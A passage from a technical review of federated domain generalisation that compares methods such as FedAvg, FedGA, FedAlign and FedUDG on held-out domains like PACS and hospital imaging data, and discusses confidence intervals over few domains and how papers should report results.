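| ARIA (vessels) | 0.89 |
| IOSTAR (vessels) | 0.89 |
| Kvasir-SEG (polyps) | 0.75 |
| MSD (prostate) | 0.25 |
| BUS (breast tumours) | −0.04 |

The claim holds up well for vessels. For breast tumours, there is no relationship, and FedLWS itself is a counterexample because it came last on participating clients, almost 3 points behind the next method, but third on the unseen images. But all seven methods scored within about 1 point of each other on that unseen dataset, so their order may be mostly chance. None of these correlations is precise, because each is based on only seven methods.

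Even though the correlation for polyps is high, a method's participating mean can fail to reveal a large drop on an unseen domain. FedLWS and FedProx had almost the same participating mean, 73.58% and 73.77%, but scored 20.69% and 72.99% on Kvasir-SEG. A federation that compared the two on its own data would have had no sign that FedLWS would fail.

The test also leaves out some of the methods that did best on participating clients. FedBN, the most reliable method in Zhu and colleagues' overall comparison, lets each client keep its own batch-normalisation layers. Hospital D has no such layers when it joins, so there is no complete FedBN model to give it. The best method for a federation's members may thus be unusable for a newcomer. The researchers therefore ran the unseen test only on methods that produce one shared model, and even among these they left out FedRDN, which had the highest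 mean across participating clients on polyps.

### Changes that the image benchmarks leave out

A new client often differs in its **label proportions** as well as its style, and accuracy alone can hide the consequences. Suppose a model detects 90% of tumours and wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans. If half of hospital A's scans show a tumour, 90% of the flags there are correct. At hospital D, where only one in ten scans shows a tumour, only 50% of the flags are correct, although accuracy is 90% at both hospitals.

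*FedUDG* uses the Dirichlet method to make class proportions uneven among the source clients, with $\alpha$ at 10, 1 and 0.1. As $\alpha$ fell from 10 to 0.1, its own method's accuracy on held-out domains dropped from 79.1% to 71.0% on a seven-class part of DomainNet, and from 74.4% to 62.9% on VLCS. This experiment measures the harm from uneven source clients, but it doesn't test what happens when the held-out client's own class proportions change.

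Bai and colleagues include two datasets that test the model on a subgroup that was present in training. In CelebA, the model predicts hair colour and the groups are men and women. In CivilComments, it detects malicious comments that mention different demographic groups. FedAvg's score on CelebA was 0.77 with pooled data, 0.61 with 100 evenly mixed clients and 0.45 with complete separation. The corresponding scores on CivilComments were 0.54, 0.36 and 0.33. Federation therefore lowered the subgroup scores far more than the score on the held-out domain in PACS, even though the model had seen examples of the subgroups.

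**New classes** never appear in the usual rotation, because every domain in PACS has the same seven. A classifier trained on those seven has to label a cow as a horse or another of the seven. The equivalent at hospital D would be a disease that A, B and C never recorded. The model needs a way to flag cases that fit none of its classes, and held-out accuracy doesn't measure this. Liao and colleagues try to detect unknown classes, which is a separate problem.

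The data from a hospital already in the federation can **change over time**. Hospital A, for example, may replace its scanner or begin to see different patients. Leaving out a hospital doesn't test for this. Researchers would have to train on earlier scans and test on later ones from the same hospital, but the federated experiments described here divide their data by source, not by date.

**Clients without labels** are common, because labelling medical images takes an expert's time. *FedUDG* tests this situation with four protocols, all with the same classes at every client.

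| Protocol | Held-out domain | Clients with labels | Clients without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS and DomainNet together | One PACS domain | The other three PACS domains | All six DomainNet domains |
| DomainNet, seven classes | One of six domains | One client in each remaining domain | Two clients in each remaining domain |
| VLCS | One of four domains | One client in each remaining domain | Two clients in each remaining domain |
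| One labelled source | One domain | One other domain | All remaining domains |

The second and third protocols vary how uneven the class proportions are, and the first has one setting with uneven proportions. The first protocol still trains on unlabelled sketches from DomainNet when the PACS sketches are held out.

In the FedUDG method, the server keeps a slowly changing copy of the model and uses it to label the images at clients that have no labels. The model trains on one of these labels only if the copy's two classifiers, one of which learns only from true labels, agree with high confidence. Towards the end of training, this rule accepted 81% of the unlabelled images, and 91% of the accepted labels were right.

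In the smallest version of the first protocol, the full method scored 86.6% on held-out PACS domains with the unlabelled clients and 83.1% without them. But unlabelled data can also lower accuracy. Four earlier methods for partly labelled federations scored between 78.4% and 81.1%, below the 82.2% that FedAvg scored using only the labelled clients. Those four methods were designed to perform well on participating clients, and wrong guesses about unlabelled images can reinforce features that work in only one domain.

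The fourth protocol is the hardest. FedUDG reached 96% on photographs when only art paintings were labelled, but 36% on sketches when only photographs were labelled, even though it also trained on unlabelled paintings and cartoons in that case.

Hospitals may also need a formal **privacy guarantee**, which most of these tests leave out. In the differentially private version of *FedUDG*, a smaller value of the parameter epsilon means stronger protection. Mean accuracy on held-out PACS domains fell from 86.6% without the guarantee to 56.7% at an epsilon of about 17. At an epsilon of 5.7, it was 24.5%, not far above the 14% expected from guessing.

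## Do methods built for unseen domains beat plain averaging?

Methods built for unseen domains do not reliably beat plain averaging (FedAvg). In independent tests by Bai and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, they mostly matched FedAvg or scored below it. Papers that propose new methods do report gains over FedAvg, including three from 2025 and 2026 that report gains of 4 to 6 points on PACS. But in two of those three, most of the gain remains when the new training technique is removed or comes from extra unlabelled data. Four held-out domains are also too few to show that a gain of a few points would carry over to a fifth.

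### How the methods work

Some methods give each client a taste of the other clients' image styles. In FedDG, a client mixes an image's frequency amplitudes with another client's, then rebuilds the image using the original phases of the frequencies, which carry most of the layout. CCST (cross-client style transfer) exchanges simpler statistics, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel in a network's features. To give a feature value $x$ from client $i$ the style of client $j$, it computes

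$$x' = \sigma_j\,\frac{x-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} + \mu_j.$$

Suppose a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on hospital A's scans, and a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 on B's. A value of 14 is two standard deviations above A's mean, so it becomes 60, which is two standard deviations above B's mean. The overall level and contrast change, but a tumour that stood out from its surroundings still does. *FedAlign* (Gupta, Sutar and colleagues, 2025) blends the two sets of statistics instead of replacing one with the other. It also trains the network to give similar features and predictions for the original and restyled images.

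Researchers disagree about whether this sharing is safe. Gupta and colleagues argue that means and standard deviations contain too little information to reconstruct an image. *Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion* treats sharing them as a possible privacy risk, and Bai and colleagues raise the same concern about FedDG's amplitudes.

Other methods try to learn features that are common to all clients. FedSR does this by keeping the features simple. Each client minimises

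$$L_{\text{class}} + a\,\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 + b\,I(x;z\mid y),$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and $z$ is the feature vector for image $x$. The last term measures how much $z$ still reveals about the image once the label $y$ is known. Suppose two networks classify a scan equally well, but one represents it as $(3,4)$ and the other as $(1,1)$. Their squared lengths are 25 and 2. With $a=0.01$, the penalties are 0.25 and 0.02, so training favours the second network. The last term discourages details that the label doesn't require, such as scanner noise. Clients can compute both penalties without seeing anyone else's data, but a hospital with one scanner has no way to check which details change on another.

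The early method FedADG uses adversarial training to match each client's features to a shared reference distribution. A discriminator network learns to tell the two apart, while the feature extractor learns to make them indistinguishable. Each client has to train four networks at once, which Bai and colleagues found hard to tune.

A third approach changes how the server combines the clients' models. FedGA gives a client more weight when the averaged model performs much worse on its data than its local model does. FedGMA works on each parameter separately and reduces updates on which the clients disagree. Its agreement score is the absolute value of the average sign of the updates. If three hospitals propose changes of +2, +1 and +3 to a parameter, the score is 1 and the server applies the full average, +2. If they propose +4, −1 and −1, the average is +0.67 but the score is only 1/3. With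 a threshold of 0.4, this score is too low for the full update, so the server multiplies the average by the score and applies +0.22. The idea is that a change only one hospital proposes probably reflects a quirk of its data, but it could also be the change that hospital D needs.

### Four federated methods with 100 clients

Bai and colleagues tested 14 methods, including a baseline they label FedAvg, which is actually FedAdam, a variant that uses the Adam optimiser. Four of the others were designed for federated domain generalisation. The table shows their scores, multiplied by 100, with the source domains separated as far as possible among 100 clients.

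| Dataset | FedAvg | FedDG | FedADG | FedSR | FedGMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 95.4 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 53.7 | 72.4 |
| iWildCam | 19.6 | 16.7 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 94.8 | 86.9 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 81.5 |
| Py150 | 64.1 | – | – | 44.5 | 60.0 |
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 85.6 | 78.5 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| CelebA | 44.6 | 46.4 | 60.0 | 38.3 | 48.7 |
| CivilComments | 32.5 | – | – | 31.9 | 20.0 |

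FedDG and FedADG work only on images, so they have no scores on the two text datasets.

FedAvg beat all four methods on PACS, iWildCam, Camelyon17 and Py150. When the domains were less separated, it still beat them all on these datasets, except for FedADG on iWildCam, which had a macro F1 of 0.251 against FedAvg's 0.245. That lead of 0.006 is negligible, because the standard deviation across three runs was 0.010. A summary table in the paper gives the lead as 0.060, apparently because of a misplaced digit.

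Some of FedAvg's leads are negligible too. On PACS, it was 1.1 points ahead of FedDG, while each method's standard deviation across runs was about 2 points. That gap is too small to show that FedDG is worse, but FedDG brought no visible benefit for its extra training time. A round on PACS took 143 seconds with FedAvg and 352 with FedDG. On CelebA, the times were 298 and 9,232 seconds, although some of the difference may be due to the machines used.

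FedDG's 2-point lead on FEMNIST is weak evidence about performance on new domains, because a new writer is barely a domain shift. The gains on CelebA are larger, but its test subgroup was present in training. The largest came from methods for handling differences between participating clients. SCAFFOLD scored 80.0, and AFL (agnostic federated learning), which minimises the loss on the worst mixture of training domains, scored 82.8. AFL's objective suits this test because the test subgroup is part of that mixture. SCAFFOLD and AFL both scored below FedAvg on held-out photographs in PACS.

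Bai and colleagues also adapted six methods from centralised domain generalisation by running them inside each client. These methods compare domains with one another, so they reduce to the baseline when a client holds only one domain. Even when every client held the same mixture of domains, none of the six beat FedAvg on PACS or iWildCam. But on CivilComments, another subgroup test, a method that aligns feature distributions scored 63.4 against FedAvg's 35.9.

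The comparison may be unfair to complicated methods. Each method had eight hyperparameter trials, starting from the baseline's learning rate and the original paper's other settings. That is a reasonable search for FedAvg, where the learning rate is the main choice, but it covers very few of the possible configurations of FedADG, which has dozens of settings. FedADG's results also depended on the training schedule. It failed on PACS with 20 or more clients in one experiment, yet scored about 94% with 100 clients in the main one. However, a hospital federation would find FedADG just as hard to tune, and would have no labelled data from hospital D to help.

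### A large gain on Digits and losses elsewhere

Huang and colleagues tested two methods designed for domain generalisation, COPA and FedGA. They also tested KD3A and a second version of COPA, both of which train on unlabelled images from the held-out domain. The scores are means over held-out domains.

| Method | Unlabelled target images | Digits | Office-Caltech | PACS | Office-31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
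| FedAvg | No | 26.81 | 62.17 | 52.57 | 14.90 |
| COPA | No | 27.37 | 60.47 | 52.36 | 15.39 |
| FedGA | No | 42.40 | 55.35 | 47.70 | 12.67 |
| COPA, adaptation version | Yes | 44.13 | 64.27 | 61.26 | 27.00 |
| KD3A | Yes | 57.43 | 67.16 | 64.30 | 29.80 |

FedGA's 15.6-point lead over FedAvg on Digits comes almost entirely from the two handwritten-digit domains, MNIST and USPS. FedGA scored 26 points higher on MNIST and 40 points higher on USPS, but only 1 point higher on SYN and 5 points lower on SVHN. SCAFFOLD, which has no mechanism for unseen domains, showed nearly the same pattern, so the gain is probably due more to FedAvg training poorly on Digits than to FedGA's design.

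On PACS, FedGA gained 7 points on photographs and 2 on sketches, but lost 11 on paintings and 18 on cartoons. COPA stayed within 2 points of FedAvg on all four datasets.

KD3A beat FedAvg everywhere, but it solves an easier problem because it has access to the target's unlabelled images. The version of COPA with the same access scored higher than the version without it, by 4 points on Office-Caltech, 9 on PACS and 17 on Digits. These differences are larger than most of the gains claimed for new domain generalisation methods. A hospital that can supply unlabelled scans before using the model may therefore do better with adaptation.

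Other papers also compare FedGA with FedAvg on PACS, and they don't agree on which is better.

| Results in | Network | FedAvg | FedGA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 52.57 | 47.70 | −4.9 |
| Gupta and colleagues | MobileNetV3-Large | 76.94 | 76.16 | −0.8 |
| *FedUDG* | ResNet-18 | 82.15 | 83.70 | +1.6 |
| *Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion* | ResNet-50 | 82.30 | 86.92 | +4.6 |

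FedGA compared better with FedAvg in the studies where FedAvg itself scored higher, possibly because reweighting helps only once the local models are good enough for their differences to be informative. Four studies are too few to establish this, especially as they differ in much more than the network. The last pair of scores also seems to come from earlier papers rather than new runs, so the two scores may not be directly comparable. Whether FedGA beats FedAvg on PACS depends on the training setup.

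### Gains reported in 2025 and 2026

The baselines for the newer methods are much stronger than the one Huang and colleagues used. The table gives mean accuracy over the four held-out PACS domains.

| Method | Network | Runs | Spread across runs | FedAvg | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAlign (2025) | MobileNetV3-Large | 3 | Not given | 76.94 | 82.96 | 6.0 |
| Latent space inversion (2025) | ResNet-50 | 3 | ±0.2 | 82.30 | 88.21 | 5.9 |
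| FedUDG (2026) | ResNet-18 | 3 | Not given | 82.15 | 86.57 | 4.4 |

The final scores can't be used to rank the three methods, because the networks and training schedules differ. The relevant comparison is how much of each gain comes from the method itself.

#### Latent space inversion

In this method, clients share neither images nor style statistics. Each client first trains a model and sends only its final layer to the server. The server starts with random feature vectors and adjusts them until that layer assigns them the intended classes and their averages match the ones stored in the layer. It does this for each client, then uses the resulting synthetic features to train a translator that converts features from one client's distribution to another's. Clients then continue training with a penalty on the distance between an image's features and their translated versions. When the server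 averages the models, it gives more weight to parameters that strongly affect a client's output.

The paper includes a version without the penalty or the new weighting. On PACS, this version scored 86.81%, 4.5 points above the listed FedAvg score. Adding both components raised accuracy by only 1.4 points on PACS and 0.7 points on Office-Home. The 4.5-point gap must come from other differences between this version and the listed FedAvg, such as the training settings or the extra normalisation layer before the classifier. The stripped-down version is therefore a better baseline than the listed FedAvg for judging the penalty and weighting.

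The size of a method's lead also depends on which score is used for its rival. gPerXAN, a method that combines two kinds of normalisation, has a published PACS score of 87.94%, but a new run with its designers' code reached only 80.72%. Latent space inversion therefore leads by 0.3 points against the published score and 7.5 against the new run. On Office-Home, it beats the new run by 12.8 points but trails the published score by 0.7. The paper states that the published results could not be reproduced, so readers can at least see both comparisons.

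The results table also probably has some scores in the wrong columns for RSC and FedDG. It gives both methods about 95% on paintings and 78% on photographs, but pretrained networks normally do much better on photographs. Such an error would make the differences by domain wrong without affecting the means.

Latent space inversion may have a practical advantage in communication, even if its accuracy gain is small. It uses 20 rounds, whereas the paper lists 40 for FedGA and 100 for gPerXAN. Each client sends about 492 million parameters over all of training, roughly half as many as with FedGA.

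#### FedUDG

*FedUDG* trained FedAvg with the same network and schedule as its own method, so its baseline is easier to interpret. Unlabelled clients account for 3.4 points of the gain on PACS, and the rest of the method for only 1.0. The result is therefore useful to a federation that has such clients, but it is not evidence that FedUDG uses labelled data much better than averaging does.

FedUDG had the highest mean in 12 of 13 settings, but some of its leads were tiny. When class proportions were fairly even, it led the best rival by 0.25 points on the seven-class part of DomainNet and by 0.11 on VLCS. Without a spread across seeds, we can't tell whether leads that small would recur in another three runs.

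#### FedAlign

FedAlign's 6-point gain on PACS came mostly from paintings (10.6 points) and sketches (8.4). FedAlign also beat FedAvg by 3.0 points on Office-Home, 1.4 on Office-Caltech and 3.8 on part of DomainNet. FedADG, another method built for unseen domains, beat FedAlign on Office-Caltech but had the lowest score of all nine methods on PACS.

The gain on PACS disappeared when another group ran the method. In *FedUDG*, FedAlign scored 82.10% and FedAvg 82.15%. FedAlign was about 2 points better on photographs and on paintings, but 1 point worse on cartoons and 3 points worse on sketches. The rerun used a ResNet-18 instead of the original MobileNet and trained for 80 rounds instead of 10. FedAlign may mainly speed up early training, or suit a smaller network better. The second group was also proposing a rival method, so it had less reason to tune FedAlign carefully.

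### What can four domains show?

A mean over four held-out domains is an estimate from four numbers. If those domains were random draws from a wider population of domains, a 95% t-interval would show how far the mean might be from the population's:

$$\bar{A} \pm t_{K-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the $K$ scores, and the multiplier $t_{K-1}$ accounts for estimating $s$ from so few scores. With four domains it is 3.18, compared with about 1.96 for a large sample.

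In the results from Huang and colleagues, FedAvg's scores on PACS were 52.28, 46.16, 60.74 and 51.12. Their mean is 52.6 and their standard deviation is 6.06, so the interval is

$$52.6 \pm 3.18 \times \frac{6.06}{\sqrt{4}} = 52.6 \pm 9.6,$$

or roughly 43% to 62%. Hospital D would care about accuracy on one new domain, which is even less certain than the average over many. The corresponding 95% interval for a single new domain replaces $s/\sqrt{K}$ with $s\sqrt{1+1/K}$ and runs from 31% to 74%.

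Comparisons between methods can be more precise because both methods face the same domains, so subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of a domain being easy or hard for both. FedProx scored 2.17 points higher than FedAvg on photographs, 3.45 higher on paintings, 3.83 lower on cartoons and 5.05 higher on sketches. The mean difference is 1.7 points, with an interval of ±6.2, so the data are compatible with FedProx being anywhere from 4 points worse on average to 8 points better. If the mean and spread of the differences stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero with about 23 domains.

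The same calculation for other comparisons on PACS gives these intervals, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Mean and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGA − FedAvg | 6.7 | −11.2 | −17.5 | 2.5 | −4.9 ± 18.1 |
| KD3A − FedAvg | 24.7 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 11.7 ± 14.4 |
| FedAlign − FedAvg | 2.8 | 10.6 | 2.2 | 8.4 | 6.0 ± 6.6 |
| FedUDG − FedAvg | 3.1 | 8.6 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.4 ± 5.2 |
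| Latent space inversion − listed FedAvg | 2.7 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 5.9 ± 3.7 |
| Latent space inversion − version without its two components | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.4 ± 2.4 |

The first two rows use scores from Huang and colleagues, and the others use scores from each method's own paper. Only one interval excludes zero, and its baseline is the FedAvg score that even the stripped-down version beat by 4.5 points. KD3A won on every domain by at least 4.6 points, but its interval includes zero because its very large gain on photographs increases the spread.

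With only four domains, counting how many each method wins can't produce a result below the usual 5% significance threshold, however large the wins are. If two methods were equally good and each domain were a coin toss, one or the other would win all four domains one time in eight.

Including more datasets gives stronger evidence. Gupta and colleagues report 16 held-out domains across four datasets, and FedAlign beat FedAvg on 14 of them, tied on one and lost on one. The mean gain is 3.6 points, with an interval of ±1.7 if the 16 domains count as independent, or ±3.1 if each dataset more cautiously counts as a single observation. Either way, FedAlign's advantage in that setup looks real. But FedAlign had no advantage on PACS in the *FedUDG* rerun, so an interval over domains doesn't show whether a gain will hold with a different network, schedule or research group.

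### Why the four runs are not independent

The t-interval assumes the four scores are independent, but leave-one-domain-out runs share most of their training data. For example, the model tested on photographs and the model tested on paintings both train on cartoons and sketches. Sketches are training data in three runs and test data in the fourth, so if many of them had wrong labels, all four scores could be lower.

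Suppose every pair of scores has the same correlation $\rho$. The true variance of their mean is then larger or smaller than the usual estimate $s^2/K$ by a factor of, on average,

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

With four domains and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is $1.6/0.8 = 2$, so the interval should be about 1.4 times as wide. FedProx's ±6.2 would become ±8.7. A negative correlation would make the interval narrower. Researchers can't estimate $\rho$ from a single set of four scores, so they can't simply correct for it.

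The PACS domains are not random draws either, so the intervals are best read as a rough check. If a gain is small compared with its variation across the four domains, those domains provide little evidence that it will appear on a fifth.

### Seeds and domains answer different questions

When a paper reports $88.21 \pm 0.2$, the 0.2 covers only variation between training runs with different random seeds on the same four domains. It doesn't include variation between domains, so accuracy on a new domain may not be close to 88%.

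A simple model separates the two. Let $G_{k,r}$ be a method's gain on domain $k$ with seed $r$:

$$G_{k,r} = g + d_k + e_{k,r}.$$

Here $g$ is the average gain over all possible domains, $d_k$ is how much domain $k$ departs from it, and $e_{k,r}$ is the effect of the seed. With $K$ domains and $R$ seeds, the variance of the mean gain is

$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{KR},$$

where $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the two effects. More seeds reduce only the second part. Suppose $\sigma_d$ is 4 points and $\sigma_e$ is 1 point. With four domains and three seeds, the standard error is 2.02 points. Using 100 seeds lowers it to 2.00, whereas using eight domains with three seeds lowers it to 1.43.

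The two components of latent space inversion add 1.4 points on PACS. If ±0.2 is the standard deviation over three seeds, and the stripped-down version varies as much, the interval for the gain across seeds is about ±0.5, so the components probably do help on these four domains. The interval across domains is ±2.4, so the same results don't show whether the components would help on a new style.

A claim that one method beats another on PACS, or that one component improves a method's PACS score, needs several seeds but no theory about other domains. A claim about unseen domains in general needs many domains, preferably from several datasets. For hospital D, tests on even a large collection of drawings and photographs would be a poor substitute for tests on other hospitals.

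Huang and colleagues used one fixed seed, so FedProx's 1.7-point lead over FedAvg could be partly luck, even on PACS. KD3A's 31-point lead on Digits is far larger than any plausible variation between runs, so a single seed is enough to support it.

### What should a paper report?

Bai and colleagues recommend always including FedAvg in comparisons. Its score is most useful when it comes from the same code, network, initial weights, image augmentation and training schedule as the new method's. If the score is copied from another paper, the gap between the two methods includes the effect of everything else that changed. FedAvg also needs as much tuning as the new method, and the same rule for choosing the model.

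The paper should also test the new method with its new parts removed. If this version already beats the listed FedAvg by several points, as it did with latent space inversion, either the baseline is too weak or the two setups differ. If the method uses extra data, the paper should also test it without that data. *FedUDG* does this, so its gain is easy to divide between the training technique and the unlabelled images.

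Papers should report results for every domain and seed, not only the mean, so that readers can calculate paired differences and see whether a method gained a little everywhere or a lot on one domain. Any figure after a ± sign should be labelled as a standard deviation or a confidence interval, and the label should say whether it describes variation across seeds or domains. For small test sets such as DSLR, papers should also give the number of images.

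Huang and colleagues complain that many federated learning papers leave out their experimental setup, code, running time or memory use. Running time matters because a hospital might reasonably refuse a method that takes 30 times as long for one extra point. A paper should also list what clients send besides their models, because some hospitals' privacy rules may forbid methods that rely on sharing image styles.

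Finally, a believable gain should appear on more than one dataset and with more than one network. The best evidence would be a rerun by researchers who have no competing method and who tune the new one enough to test it fairly. FedGA's gain on PACS changed sign between papers, and FedAlign's vanished in a rival's test, so a single favourable table is weak evidence even when the results vary little across seeds.
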